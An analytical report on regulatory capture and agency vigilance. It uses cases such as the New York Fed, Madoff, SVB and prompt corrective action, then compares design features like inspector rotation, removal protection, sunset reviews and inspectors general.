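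Supervisors usually begin with the mildest way to demand a change, a private letter to the bank's directors listing Matters Requiring Attention. The Fed has a more urgent version, Matters Requiring Immediate Attention. Next they can ask the bank to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is also private. They can then issue a public formal order, such as an order to stop a practice, and as a last resort they can close the bank.

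Supervisors keep their ratings and letters confidential because news that a bank is in trouble can start a run on it. Outsiders therefore can't tell a patient supervisor from a timid one until a bank fails. In the bargaining model set out earlier, secrecy lowers c, the amount an official loses by being lenient, at any agency age.

Supervisors assign each of the largest banks its own team of examiners, many of whom work permanently inside the bank. In March 2018, according to GAO, the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, or about 36 per bank. These banks held about 86 per cent of national banking assets.

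### Beim and Segarra at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises most of Wall Street's biggest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the crisis. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers wanted everyone to agree, which watered down the findings, and meetings about growing risks ended without a decision. One manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. The New York Fed kept his report secret until 2011, when the commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents.

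Beim's evidence came from interviews, and staff explaining a disaster have a reason to blame the people above them. But they thought nobody outside would read their answers, so they had little reason to protect the institution. Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed suffered from weak capture. The manager's remark is about how quickly a newcomer adapts, which has more to do with an agency's culture than its age.

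The New York Fed then hired the kind of outspoken specialist Beim had recommended. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, joined in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

Many of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. Santander, a Spanish bank, agreed to pay Goldman to hold some of the shares in Santander's Brazilian business for a few years, so that Santander would need less capital. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and put the fee at $40 million. Goldman's conduct in 2008 had disappointed him, but the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him not to claim powers that the Fed lacked. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's approval, but when a Goldman executive said that the clause existed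 only for Goldman's benefit, the team did not pursue it. Afterwards one examiner worried that too much pressure would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law already required it to answer the Fed's questions.

Segarra's main task was to check whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not, and the Fed's compliance specialists at other banks agreed. Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and spent 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change her finding. She refused, though she said she would accept it if her superiors overruled her. A week later he dismissed her. The New York Fed says it dismissed her for poor performance, and a judge rejected her lawsuit without ruling on whether she was right. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code would not meet the Fed's guidance.

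The tapes are strong evidence that Beim's complaint about consensus was still true three years later, even though Segarra chose what to record and some colleagues found her abrasive. They are weaker evidence of capture, since ProPublica reported no reward for leniency and the Fed's lawyers may have been right about the limits of its powers.

### What GAO's auditors found

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) examined whether supervisors protect themselves against capture. It found that the Fed had rules to limit the revolving door but could not tell whether they worked, because it did not systematically record where its examiners had worked before or where they went next. The Fed's regional banks were rotating the heads of supervisory teams every five years and had begun moving staff out of the banks they supervised, partly to keep them from absorbing those banks' outlook. The Fed carried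 out all six of GAO's recommendations, but took until September 2024, nearly seven years, to finish.

The OCC was more resistant. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC made examiners delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to record the discussions behind important decisions. It assessed its own risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners moved between banks. It rejected five of GAO's nine recommendations but later carried out seven of them, including keeping better records of why a proposed warning never reached a bank. It still refused to track its informal recommendations to banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a similar audit of the FDIC, also found weak documentation.

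These audits tested safeguards rather than decisions, so they can't show that any examiner favoured a bank. An agency with perfect records could still be lenient, though its leniency would be easier to detect.

### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Comparing how strict two supervisors are is usually hard because banks can choose between them. A weak bank may pick the gentler one, and its bad ratings would then make that supervisor look strict. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem.

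Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have alternated at most healthy state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Because the rotation follows a calendar, federal examiners should not, on average, find a bank in worse shape than state examiners do. Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank's ratings under the two kinds of examiner from 1996 to 2010. Most ratings stayed the same from one examination to the next. The table shows which examiners changed the rest.

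| Change in a bank's rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, where the Fed alternates with a state | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades, where the FDIC alternates with a state | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The paper describes federal examiners as about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, but its overall figures come to about 1.6 times. The gap was wider for serious downgrades. Among the rating's components, it was widest for management, which leaves the most to an examiner's judgement. Banks also adjusted during federal turns, reporting more bad loans, holding more capital and making lower profits, but they did not slow their lending.

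Strict supervision is only useful if it prevents harm, and states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts did have more bank failures. A local recession could explain both the leniency and the failures, since it makes banks fail and makes officials reluctant to add to the damage. But the individual banks on which state and federal examiners differed most were also more likely to fail later, which is harder to explain by the local economy. Even so, examiners might disagree more about borderline banks, and those banks might fail more often regardless of leniency.

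State supervisors were unhappy with the study, and their association, CSBS (2012), sent comments on an early draft. A critic in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* complained of bias because two of the four authors worked in the Fed system. One of the academic coauthors replied that the ratings are confidential, so the study needed collaborators with access to them. The Fed ties are a good reason to want an independent replication, but they can't explain why ratings rose and fell with a fixed rotation schedule.

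Local unemployment was the best predictor of how lenient state examiners were. State examiners also had less money and expertise than federal examiners. The data did not support the revolving door as a cause. The Fed was over eighty years old when the data began, so age had not made it more lenient than the state agencies. The difference in leniency seems to come from whom the examiners answer to, since a state official sees the jobs that a local bank supports, while the whole country shares the cost of a failure through the FDIC's insurance fund.

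### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, told investors he was trading shares for them, but he was paying earlier clients with later clients' money until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in August 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. It had carried out two investigations and three examinations without checking whether the trades were real.

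A simple check could have exposed Madoff's fraud. In May 2006 he gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that held his shares, and expected them to catch him, but nobody asked the clearing house what the account contained. On one day in January 2005, a single client's statements had shown about $2.5 billion of shares in large companies, while the account held less than $18 million of them. In an earlier examination, staff had drafted a letter asking another body for trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review.

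Kotz found no evidence that Madoff had bribed or improperly influenced anyone. He blamed inexperienced staff and poor planning, and found that examiners had looked for a type of misconduct they were familiar with instead of the one described in the complaints. When Madoff contradicted himself, the examiners accepted his explanations. This is an extreme case of soft capture, since the SEC relied on the suspect for evidence about himself.

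Age explains little about the SEC's failure to catch Madoff. The agency was 58 when it received the first complaint and 74 when he confessed, but it failed in much the same way in 1992 as in 2006. Incentives seem more important, because an investigator gains little by spending months investigating a respected man who will probably turn out to be innocent.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to spend their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

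According to an April review led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve (2023), SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average at similar banks. Twelve required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. But sixteen were less than a year old, so the high number partly reflects supervision that had recently become stricter. Most of the findings also concerned problems other than those that brought the bank down. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners raised that one on 15 November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed.

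The Federal Reserve treated Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) as a regional bank until 2021. It rated the bank satisfactory every year from 2017, and rated its liquidity strong. Examiners spent fewer hours on SVB between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in February 2021, which meant closer supervision, but the Fed assembled the new supervisory team only afterwards.

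The new team soon found serious weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity, and in autumn 2021 it considered downgrading the bank. The team and its overseers decided that they lacked the evidence, because the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only months before. The downgrade came in August 2022. On 1 December the team sent senior officials a memo naming liquidity as SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already moved out $49 billion that year. When SVB failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade, officials were still drafting the memorandum of understanding that should normally have followed it.

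At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, too, a good record led supervisors to look less closely, and staff came to demand more proof than the law required. The Fed's Board in Washington, which checked the supervisors' work, did no better. It rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. Board staff also took part in decisions about large banks, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

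Barr's review placed much of the blame on political decisions. Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed then raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Staff also said the Fed's leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers at the time would not support it.

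Others put more of the blame on the examiners. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision of SVB as a regional bank had not changed as the bank's risks did. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, notes that the inspector general was harder on the staff than Barr was and did not blame a softer culture. The staff interviewed for Barr's review had an obvious reason to blame their leaders. But the higher threshold is documented, and even by Davis Polk's account the inspector general thought that the looser rules had weakened supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The examiners were still at fault for giving SVB strong liquidity ratings.

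### Prompt corrective action

Supervisors had also waited too long in the 1980s, when the Federal Home Loan Bank Board let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. The clean-up cost taxpayers well over $100 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which leaves supervisors less choice when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below set levels. The table uses the simplest measure, core capital as a share of assets. Other tests take the riskiness of the assets into account.

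| Capital as a share of assets | Category | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | Nothing |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | Little |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a plan to raise capital, and faces limits on its growth |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | The supervisor must also impose a stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
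| 2% or less (a narrower measure of capital) | Critically undercapitalised | The supervisor must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Officials who have no choice cannot trade leniency for favors, so the rule ought to prevent capture as well as delay. The results have been disappointing. A 2011 GAO review found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital during the crisis and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through the process. Most officials GAO interviewed still thought the rule useful, because it encourages banks to raise capital early and makes closures more orderly.

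The main weakness is that reported capital falls late. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 40 in long-term bonds, and capital of 8. If interest rates rise and the bonds lose 18 per cent of their value, the bank loses 7.2 and has only 0.8 of real capital left. But if it says it will hold the bonds until they mature, it does not have to deduct the loss. Its reported capital is still 8 per cent, so the rule requires no action. SVB was in a similar position, and counted as well capitalised until the week it failed.

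Examiners also influence the capital ratio that triggers the rule. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge, so a lenient examiner can delay the trigger by accepting a bank's optimistic view of its loans. GAO suggested adding warning signs other than capital. One safeguard in the 1991 law doesn't depend on ratios. An inspector general must investigate any bank failure that costs the insurance fund a large sum, which is why the Fed's inspector general reviewed SVB.

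### Ageing, politics and incentives

The New York Fed is the best candidate for ageing in the sense Bernstein and Downs meant. Layers of review and a habit of consensus tend to build up over decades, and at the New York Fed both persisted through a crisis and a reorganisation. But nobody studied the bank's culture when it was young, so the bank may always have been deferential.

The Fed's staffing fits a shorter cycle, which starts at the last disaster rather than at the agency's founding. Its supervisory staff grew steadily from 2009 to 2016, after the financial crisis, then shrank by 3 per cent by 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. This resembles the fading of caution that James Reason described. The Fed was 95 when its staff began to grow, so its age did not prevent it from responding to the crisis. The later decline was also partly a political choice, since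 Congress and officials appointed by the president loosened the rules in 2018.

### Supervision since 2025

The Trump administration's appointees eased supervision after SVB's failure, when tougher supervision might have been expected. In October 2025 the Fed told its supervision and regulation staff in Washington that it would cut their numbers by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350, by the end of 2026. It also issued new operating principles telling examiners to concentrate on risks that could materially damage a bank's finances, spend less time on procedures and paperwork, and rely more on other supervisors' work.

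The Fed also changed its ratings for large banks. A single "Deficient-1" rating, the milder of the two failing grades, no longer stops a bank from counting as well managed or creates a presumption that the Fed will take enforcement action. SVB's holding company had exactly one such rating in August 2022, and officials were drafting a memorandum because of that presumption.

Other agencies made similar changes. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit Matters Requiring Attention mainly to practices likely to cause material financial harm. The FDIC had already planned to cut its staff by about a fifth. All three agencies moved to stop examiners from marking banks down for risks to their reputation. The White House review that independent commissions now face also covers the Fed's supervisory rules, but not its interest rate decisions.

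Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, argues that examiners had lost sight of the most important risks. At SVB, they made thirteen findings on computers and data and one on interest rates, which supports her view. Reputational risk is also vague enough for officials to use it against lawful customers they dislike. Segarra had complained that her fellow examiners at Goldman spent too much time on such abstract questions.

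Barr, who was still a governor, publicly opposed the changes. Poor management usually shows before losses do. In May 2022 examiners criticised SVB's board, risk management and internal audit while its reported capital still looked healthy. An examiner who must first show likely financial harm may act too late, which is also the problem with prompt corrective action. Demands for more proof had also slowed the team supervising SVB in 2021.

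Bowman is right about where examiners should focus, but a higher standard of proof and a smaller staff don't make them better at examining those areas. A fair test would be whether they now issue fewer warnings and follow up on them faster. Because the warnings are confidential, outsiders will probably find out only when another bank fails and an inspector general reviews the files.

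## Which design features have kept regulators vigilant?

After most of these failures, lawmakers or agency heads moved inspectors between sites, split agencies with conflicting duties, or gave auditors the right to examine an agency's internal workings. Other features, such as protecting commissioners from dismissal, go back to the first American commissions.

The evidence that these design features keep an agency vigilant varies widely in quality. Controlled studies have tested a few of them by comparing similar inspections or firms and holding other differences constant. For others, there are only histories of single cases or comparisons between whole agencies, which differ in many ways at once.

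### Sending a different inspector

Agencies rotate inspectors because someone who visits the same site for years may become friendly with its managers or stop noticing long-standing problems. Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited many times. Jin and Lee attributed part of the gap to differences in strictness between inspectors and part to fresh eyes.

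*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used seven years of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records to study a more serious outcome, whether a medical-device factory later had to recall a product. The results of an investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted later recalls well, but inspection results stopped predicting recalls as the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall was also 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

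The second of those figures rests on few cases. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. FDA managers also chose which inspectors to send, so they may have sent the same inspector back to plants that already worried them.

According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the society that published the study, never sending the same investigator to a plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, for $800,000 in extra travel. The estimated reduction looks high. Two-thirds of visits were already an investigator's first to the plant, so if all plants were otherwise alike, removing the extra risk of repeat visits would prevent only about 8 per cent of recalls. The larger figure could still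 be right if plants that get repeat visits have more recalls to begin with. But even if the policy prevented only 8 per cent of the sample's 409 recalls a year, the extra travel would cost less than $25,000 per recall prevented.

Ball and colleagues also suggest a milder rule that would let an investigator return to a plant but not inspect it twice in a row. Nearly three-quarters of the repeat visits in their data were consecutive, so this would change about a quarter of all inspections.

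Better tools might achieve some of the same gain. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11 per cent more violations after the state gave them handheld devices that listed about 1,000 things to check. Such reminders help inspectors who have stopped looking for problems, but not those who see a problem and let it pass.

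Rotating inspectors loses expertise. An inspector can learn a restaurant in an afternoon, but a nuclear plant takes far longer, so the NRC loses much more knowledge by limiting postings. Leaver found that electricity commissioners with longer terms were tougher on utilities, which seems to count against rotation. Her commissioners, however, judged accounts and did not search sites. The results are consistent if familiarity makes officials worse at finding problems while experience helps them decide what to do about them.

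### Protecting officials from dismissal

Legal insulation addresses the mission drift that follows each change of government. American law has relied mainly on removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an agency's leaders only for stated causes, and on staggered terms, which stop one president from replacing them all at once. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, the five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Independent funding also protects an agency by freeing it from the legislature's annual vote on its budget. Datla and Revesz's *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* surveys these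 and other marks of independence and finds that no single one is common to every agency that people call independent. The founding law of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, never mentions removal protection.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protection for most of these bodies. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, which the law does not list as a cause for removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the court ruled six to three that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's protection on the ground that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

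The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, an agency uses executive power when it writes rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. The judgment covered only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar removal protections, and the briefing concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will. The NRC, from which President Trump removed Christopher Hanson in 2025, closely fits the court's description. The NTSB has a better argument for keeping its protections because it writes no safety rules, though it does hear pilots' appeals over their licences.

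The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she contests her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. The majority held that the law entitled her to notice and a chance to respond. It also held that the governors' protection is constitutional, because the Fed continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept outside the president's control. The lower courts must still decide whether the allegation would justify dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far.

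The court's reasons concerned interest rates and the money supply, but the same governors also oversee bank supervision. The Fed, whose leaders have legal protection, now shares American bank supervision with agencies such as the FDIC, whose leaders probably don't. Over the next decade, this may allow a rare comparison between the two kinds of agency, although the Fed had already loosened its supervision in 2025 under leaders the president had appointed in the ordinary way.

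Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, votes that need more than a bare majority, and quorums, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision. But a quorum requirement also lets a president stop an agency from acting by removing enough of its members. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed a member, and it could not decide cases for most of that year.

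It is also unclear how much vigilance the court has put at risk. The ICC and the Civil Aeronautics Board, the two best-known American examples of agencies that served their industries, both had removal protection. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's model would predict this. Removal protection matters most when the White House is pushing for leniency, and few of the agencies that critics have called captured faced that pressure.

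### Whether insulated agencies are more capable

Supporters of independent commissions have long argued that insulation attracts experts, but two recent studies disagree on whether it does. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis 2023) draws on surveys of senior federal officials in 2014 and 2020. Each official rated how skilled the workforces of five to eight other agencies were, so managers did not rate their own staff. In 2014 independent agencies scored well below executive ones, −0.45 against −0.02 on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.2. In 2020 they scored slightly higher than executive agencies, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

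The low average for 2014 is weak evidence about regulators because the list of independent bodies included Amtrak, the Postal Service and the National Endowment for the Arts. The twelve major regulatory commissions averaged 0.13, about the same as executive agencies, while the smaller bodies averaged −0.90. Six of the lowest scorers dropped out of the 2020 data, which inflates the later result. Only 24 per cent of the officials took part in the first survey and 11 per cent in the second.

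Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, used personnel records rather than opinions to score the policymaking capacity of 261 agencies. The scores reflect the education, experience, pay and number of the staff whose jobs involve making policy, and their share of the workforce. Agencies with more legal independence scored higher, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of independence. Agencies that scored one standard deviation above average were 12 per cent more likely to finish a pending major rule at any given time.

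Bednar allowed for each agency's age, reasoning that newer agencies have had less time to build capacity. Bernstein would have expected the reverse. The score includes pay, and Congress lets several independent financial regulators pay more than the usual federal scale, so some of the apparent benefit of independence could come from those pay laws.

Qualified staff are not necessarily vigilant, and Bednar warns that his scores don't measure an agency's capacity to enforce the law. The NRC ranked near the top in both studies. Its engineers were skilled enough to predict the cracks at Davis-Besse, but its managers let the plant keep running.

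Devins and Lewis also found that officials at independent agencies reported less White House influence on policy than officials at executive agencies did. But the president's appointees had the most influence at both kinds of agency, and policy changed as much under a new president at the major commissions as at executive agencies. Devins and Lewis concluded that most independent agencies could safely move into ordinary departments. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, argued instead that if presidents exert control mainly through their appointees, a president who can't fire those appointees has less control. By Walker's reasoning, *Slaughter* removed a working limit on presidential control.

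### Who pays the regulator

Bernstein and Huntington both thought commissions turn to industry partly because they need allies whenever the legislature sets their budgets. Funding from outside the legislature should reduce that need, but much depends on who provides it.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress set up in 1989 to replace the failed Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, paid more than a tenth of those fees. A savings bank could also change its charter and choose another supervisor, so the office risked losing income if it was strict. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and two years later Congress voted to abolish the office.

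The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids that problem by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve, but this helps only if the bureau's head is willing to request the money. The Supreme Court ended the director's protection from removal in 2020, and in February 2025 an acting director told the Fed that the bureau did not need its next instalment.

One randomised experiment bears on the question, although it concerned private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the factories in the study. Auditors in that group were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed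 fee from a central fund, and knew that someone would recheck some of their readings. They became 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

### Closing dates in Texas

Texas tries to prevent ossification by setting a closing date in law for most state agencies. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process, which began in 1977. An agency closes on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it, usually for another twelve years. Before that date, the agency writes a self-assessment. The commission's staff then investigate, starting with whether Texas still needs the agency, and publish a report. The commission's ten legislators and two public members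 hear testimony and vote on what to recommend. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business. The schedule currently covers 134 bodies.

In *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports that 603 reviews have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and to abolish 54 more and merge or transfer their work. So about one review in six ends an agency in some form. Many of the others changed rules that had stood for decades. For example, Texas's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935 when a 2019 review cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36.

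A review can also strengthen a regulator. After a 2021 winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans, lawmakers moved up the review of the state's electricity regulator. The review found the agency "woefully under-resourced", according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2022-23* (2023), and the legislature gave it much more money.

Abolishing an agency often just moves its work to another agency. In 2025 lawmakers let the Texas Lottery Commission lapse, after reviewers found it passive, and gave its work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. An earlier review had found that department overstretched by decades of taking on new and troubled programmes.

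The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, shows how an industry can use the sunset review process. Reviewers proposed limiting when its elected commissioners could accept campaign contributions, making them resign before running for another office, and changing the agency's misleading name. A reform bill failed in 2011. In 2013, according to the Texas Tribune (2013), the House considered a version friendlier to the industry, and even that died. The bill's sponsor, Dennis Bonnen, told the television station WFAA (2013) that "the industry is very powerful", citing what had happened to the earlier bill. Each time, lawmakers extended the agency's life without the reforms. The Sunset Advisory Commission had concluded in 2013 that an oil and gas boom made an objective regulator more important than ever.

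According to the Texas Observer's *After Eight-Year Battle Over Reforming the Railroad Commission*, the sponsors of a third bill, in 2017, kept it short to avoid another fight, leaving out the limit on contributions and the new name. The commission's closing date was not a credible threat because nobody believed that Texas would stop regulating oil, so opponents of reform only had to block a bill.

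Other states have been less committed. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, but by the 1990s several states had repealed or replaced theirs. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on the laws' results as mixed. *Get in line* (Baugus, Bose and Jacob, 2021) treats the laws chiefly as a way for legislatures to assert themselves against the executive. If that is their main use, an agency under review has a reason to please legislators, who may not want it to be vigilant.

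### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that a regulator and a firm cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and the regulator has room for judgement, but that these conditions are also the best ones for capture. Rotating officials or taking away their discretion would prevent some capture, but also some useful cooperation.

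Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the relationship between regulator and firm but adding a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue the firm. In the bargaining model set out earlier, capture requires c ≤ δv. The group raises c, the official's loss from being lenient, because it can expose leniency. Its right to sue lowers v, the value of leniency to the firm. Leaver's cautious officials would also behave better, since they would hear complaints about generous decisions as well as tough ones.

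The firm might then try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could take it from one that had become too lenient. They also accepted that an uncompromising group could prevent a settlement that would have served the public. Secrecy is another problem, because a bank supervisor that shares its findings with campaigners risks causing a run on the bank.

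Nobody has tested the full proposal, but American law contains partial versions. Workers' representatives can accompany safety inspectors, and citizens can sue polluters, or the EPA when it misses a legal duty. Lawsuits have pushed the EPA to finish its air-quality reviews, which suggests that outsiders can at least force a slow agency to act.

### Auditors and dissenters inside the agency

Inspectors general work inside agencies but can investigate them and report to Congress, which created the first large group in 1978. They address the decay that is hardest to see from outside, when officials rely on a firm's word or quietly lower their standards. Much of what the public knows about Davis-Besse, Madoff and the 737 MAX comes from their reports.

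Most of those reports came after the damage. Even an early report may not help, as the 2005 warning about the FAA's missed airline inspections showed. Inspectors general also lack job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them at once, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires.

Protected dissent lets staff object to a decision without risking their careers. It targets the pressure for consensus that David Beim found at the New York Fed. A formal procedure is not enough. The NRC had one, but the staff who wanted to shut down Davis-Besse did not use it. The inspectors who reported safety problems before Three Mile Island and at Southwest got nowhere with their superiors and had to go to the NRC's commissioners and a House committee, respectively. These cases suggest that dissent needs a route around the chain of command. They can't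 show how often ordinary dissent works, because a problem that a manager fixes quietly does not lead to an inquiry.

### Guarding a reputation

An agency may also stay vigilant to protect its reputation. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who modelled agency closures with Lewis, made this argument in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and her refusal largely spared the United States. In 1962 Congress required firms to prove that new drugs work. Carpenter argues that the FDA's power since then has rested on its reputation as the public's protector, which its officials defend before scientists, doctors, politicians and drug companies.

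The FDA was over fifty years old in 1962, so on this account a regulator can become more vigilant at that age and stay that way for decades. It was also the only agency whose budgets fit none of the three models Weingast compared.

Concern for reputation made the officials Leaver describes timid and those Carpenter describes strict, because different mistakes became public. In Leaver's model, only mistakes that hurt the firm get publicity. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, patients die and newspapers report it, but if it approves a good drug late, few people learn which patients an earlier approval would have saved. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to slow approvals by protesting, and the agency began to approve some drugs faster.

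Caring about its reputation can make an agency too slow, and it gives officials a reason to hide their errors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1965 when it withheld its accident study.

### The features compared

Two other remedies in the table are separating accident investigators from regulators, as at the NTSB, and forcing regulators to act, as the prompt corrective action rule does for banks.

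| Feature | Decay it targets | Grade of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating inspectors | Familiarity, missed problems | Controlled studies, all of short inspections | Lost expertise |
| Removal protection and staggered terms | Drift after elections | Comparisons of agencies, with conflicting results | Less accountability to voters |
| Independent funding | Dependence on industry support | Controlled study of private auditors; single cases for agencies | Weaker control of spending |
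| Periodic review | Stale rules and missions | Single case (Texas) | Regular openings for lobbyists |
| Seat for public-interest groups | Private bargains with firms | Single cases; mostly theory | Delay, lost confidentiality |
| Inspectors general | Hidden leniency, reliance on firms' word | Single cases | Usually too late |
| Protected dissent | Pressure for consensus | Single cases, mostly failures | Slower decisions |
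| Reputation to guard | Fading public attention | Single case (FDA) | Excess caution, concealment |
| Separate investigators | Officials judging their own decisions | Comparison of two agencies (NTSB and FAA) | No power to order changes |
| Forced action | Delay over known problems | Comparison of failed banks, disappointing | Depends on a good trigger |

The strongest evidence covers the narrowest questions. The controlled studies show that who inspects and who pays can change what an inspector reports, but none of them followed an agency for decades.

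The agencies with the best records tend to have no duty to promote the industry they oversee, and outsiders can see their lenient decisions and demand an explanation. The NTSB publishes its evidence, and the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority is separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it has refused restarts openly, though it is still young. At the FDA, doctors and patients find out when a drug the agency approved does harm. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation for decades and kept the habit after the duty ended in 1996. Outsiders mostly can't challenge lenient bank supervisors because their findings are secret. This pattern comes from only a handful of agencies, and the NTSB's job is easier than a regulator's. Protecting agency leaders from removal does not fit the pattern. The NTSB had that protection,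 but so did the ICC and the NRC, while the FDA, which sits inside an ordinary department under a single commissioner, never did.

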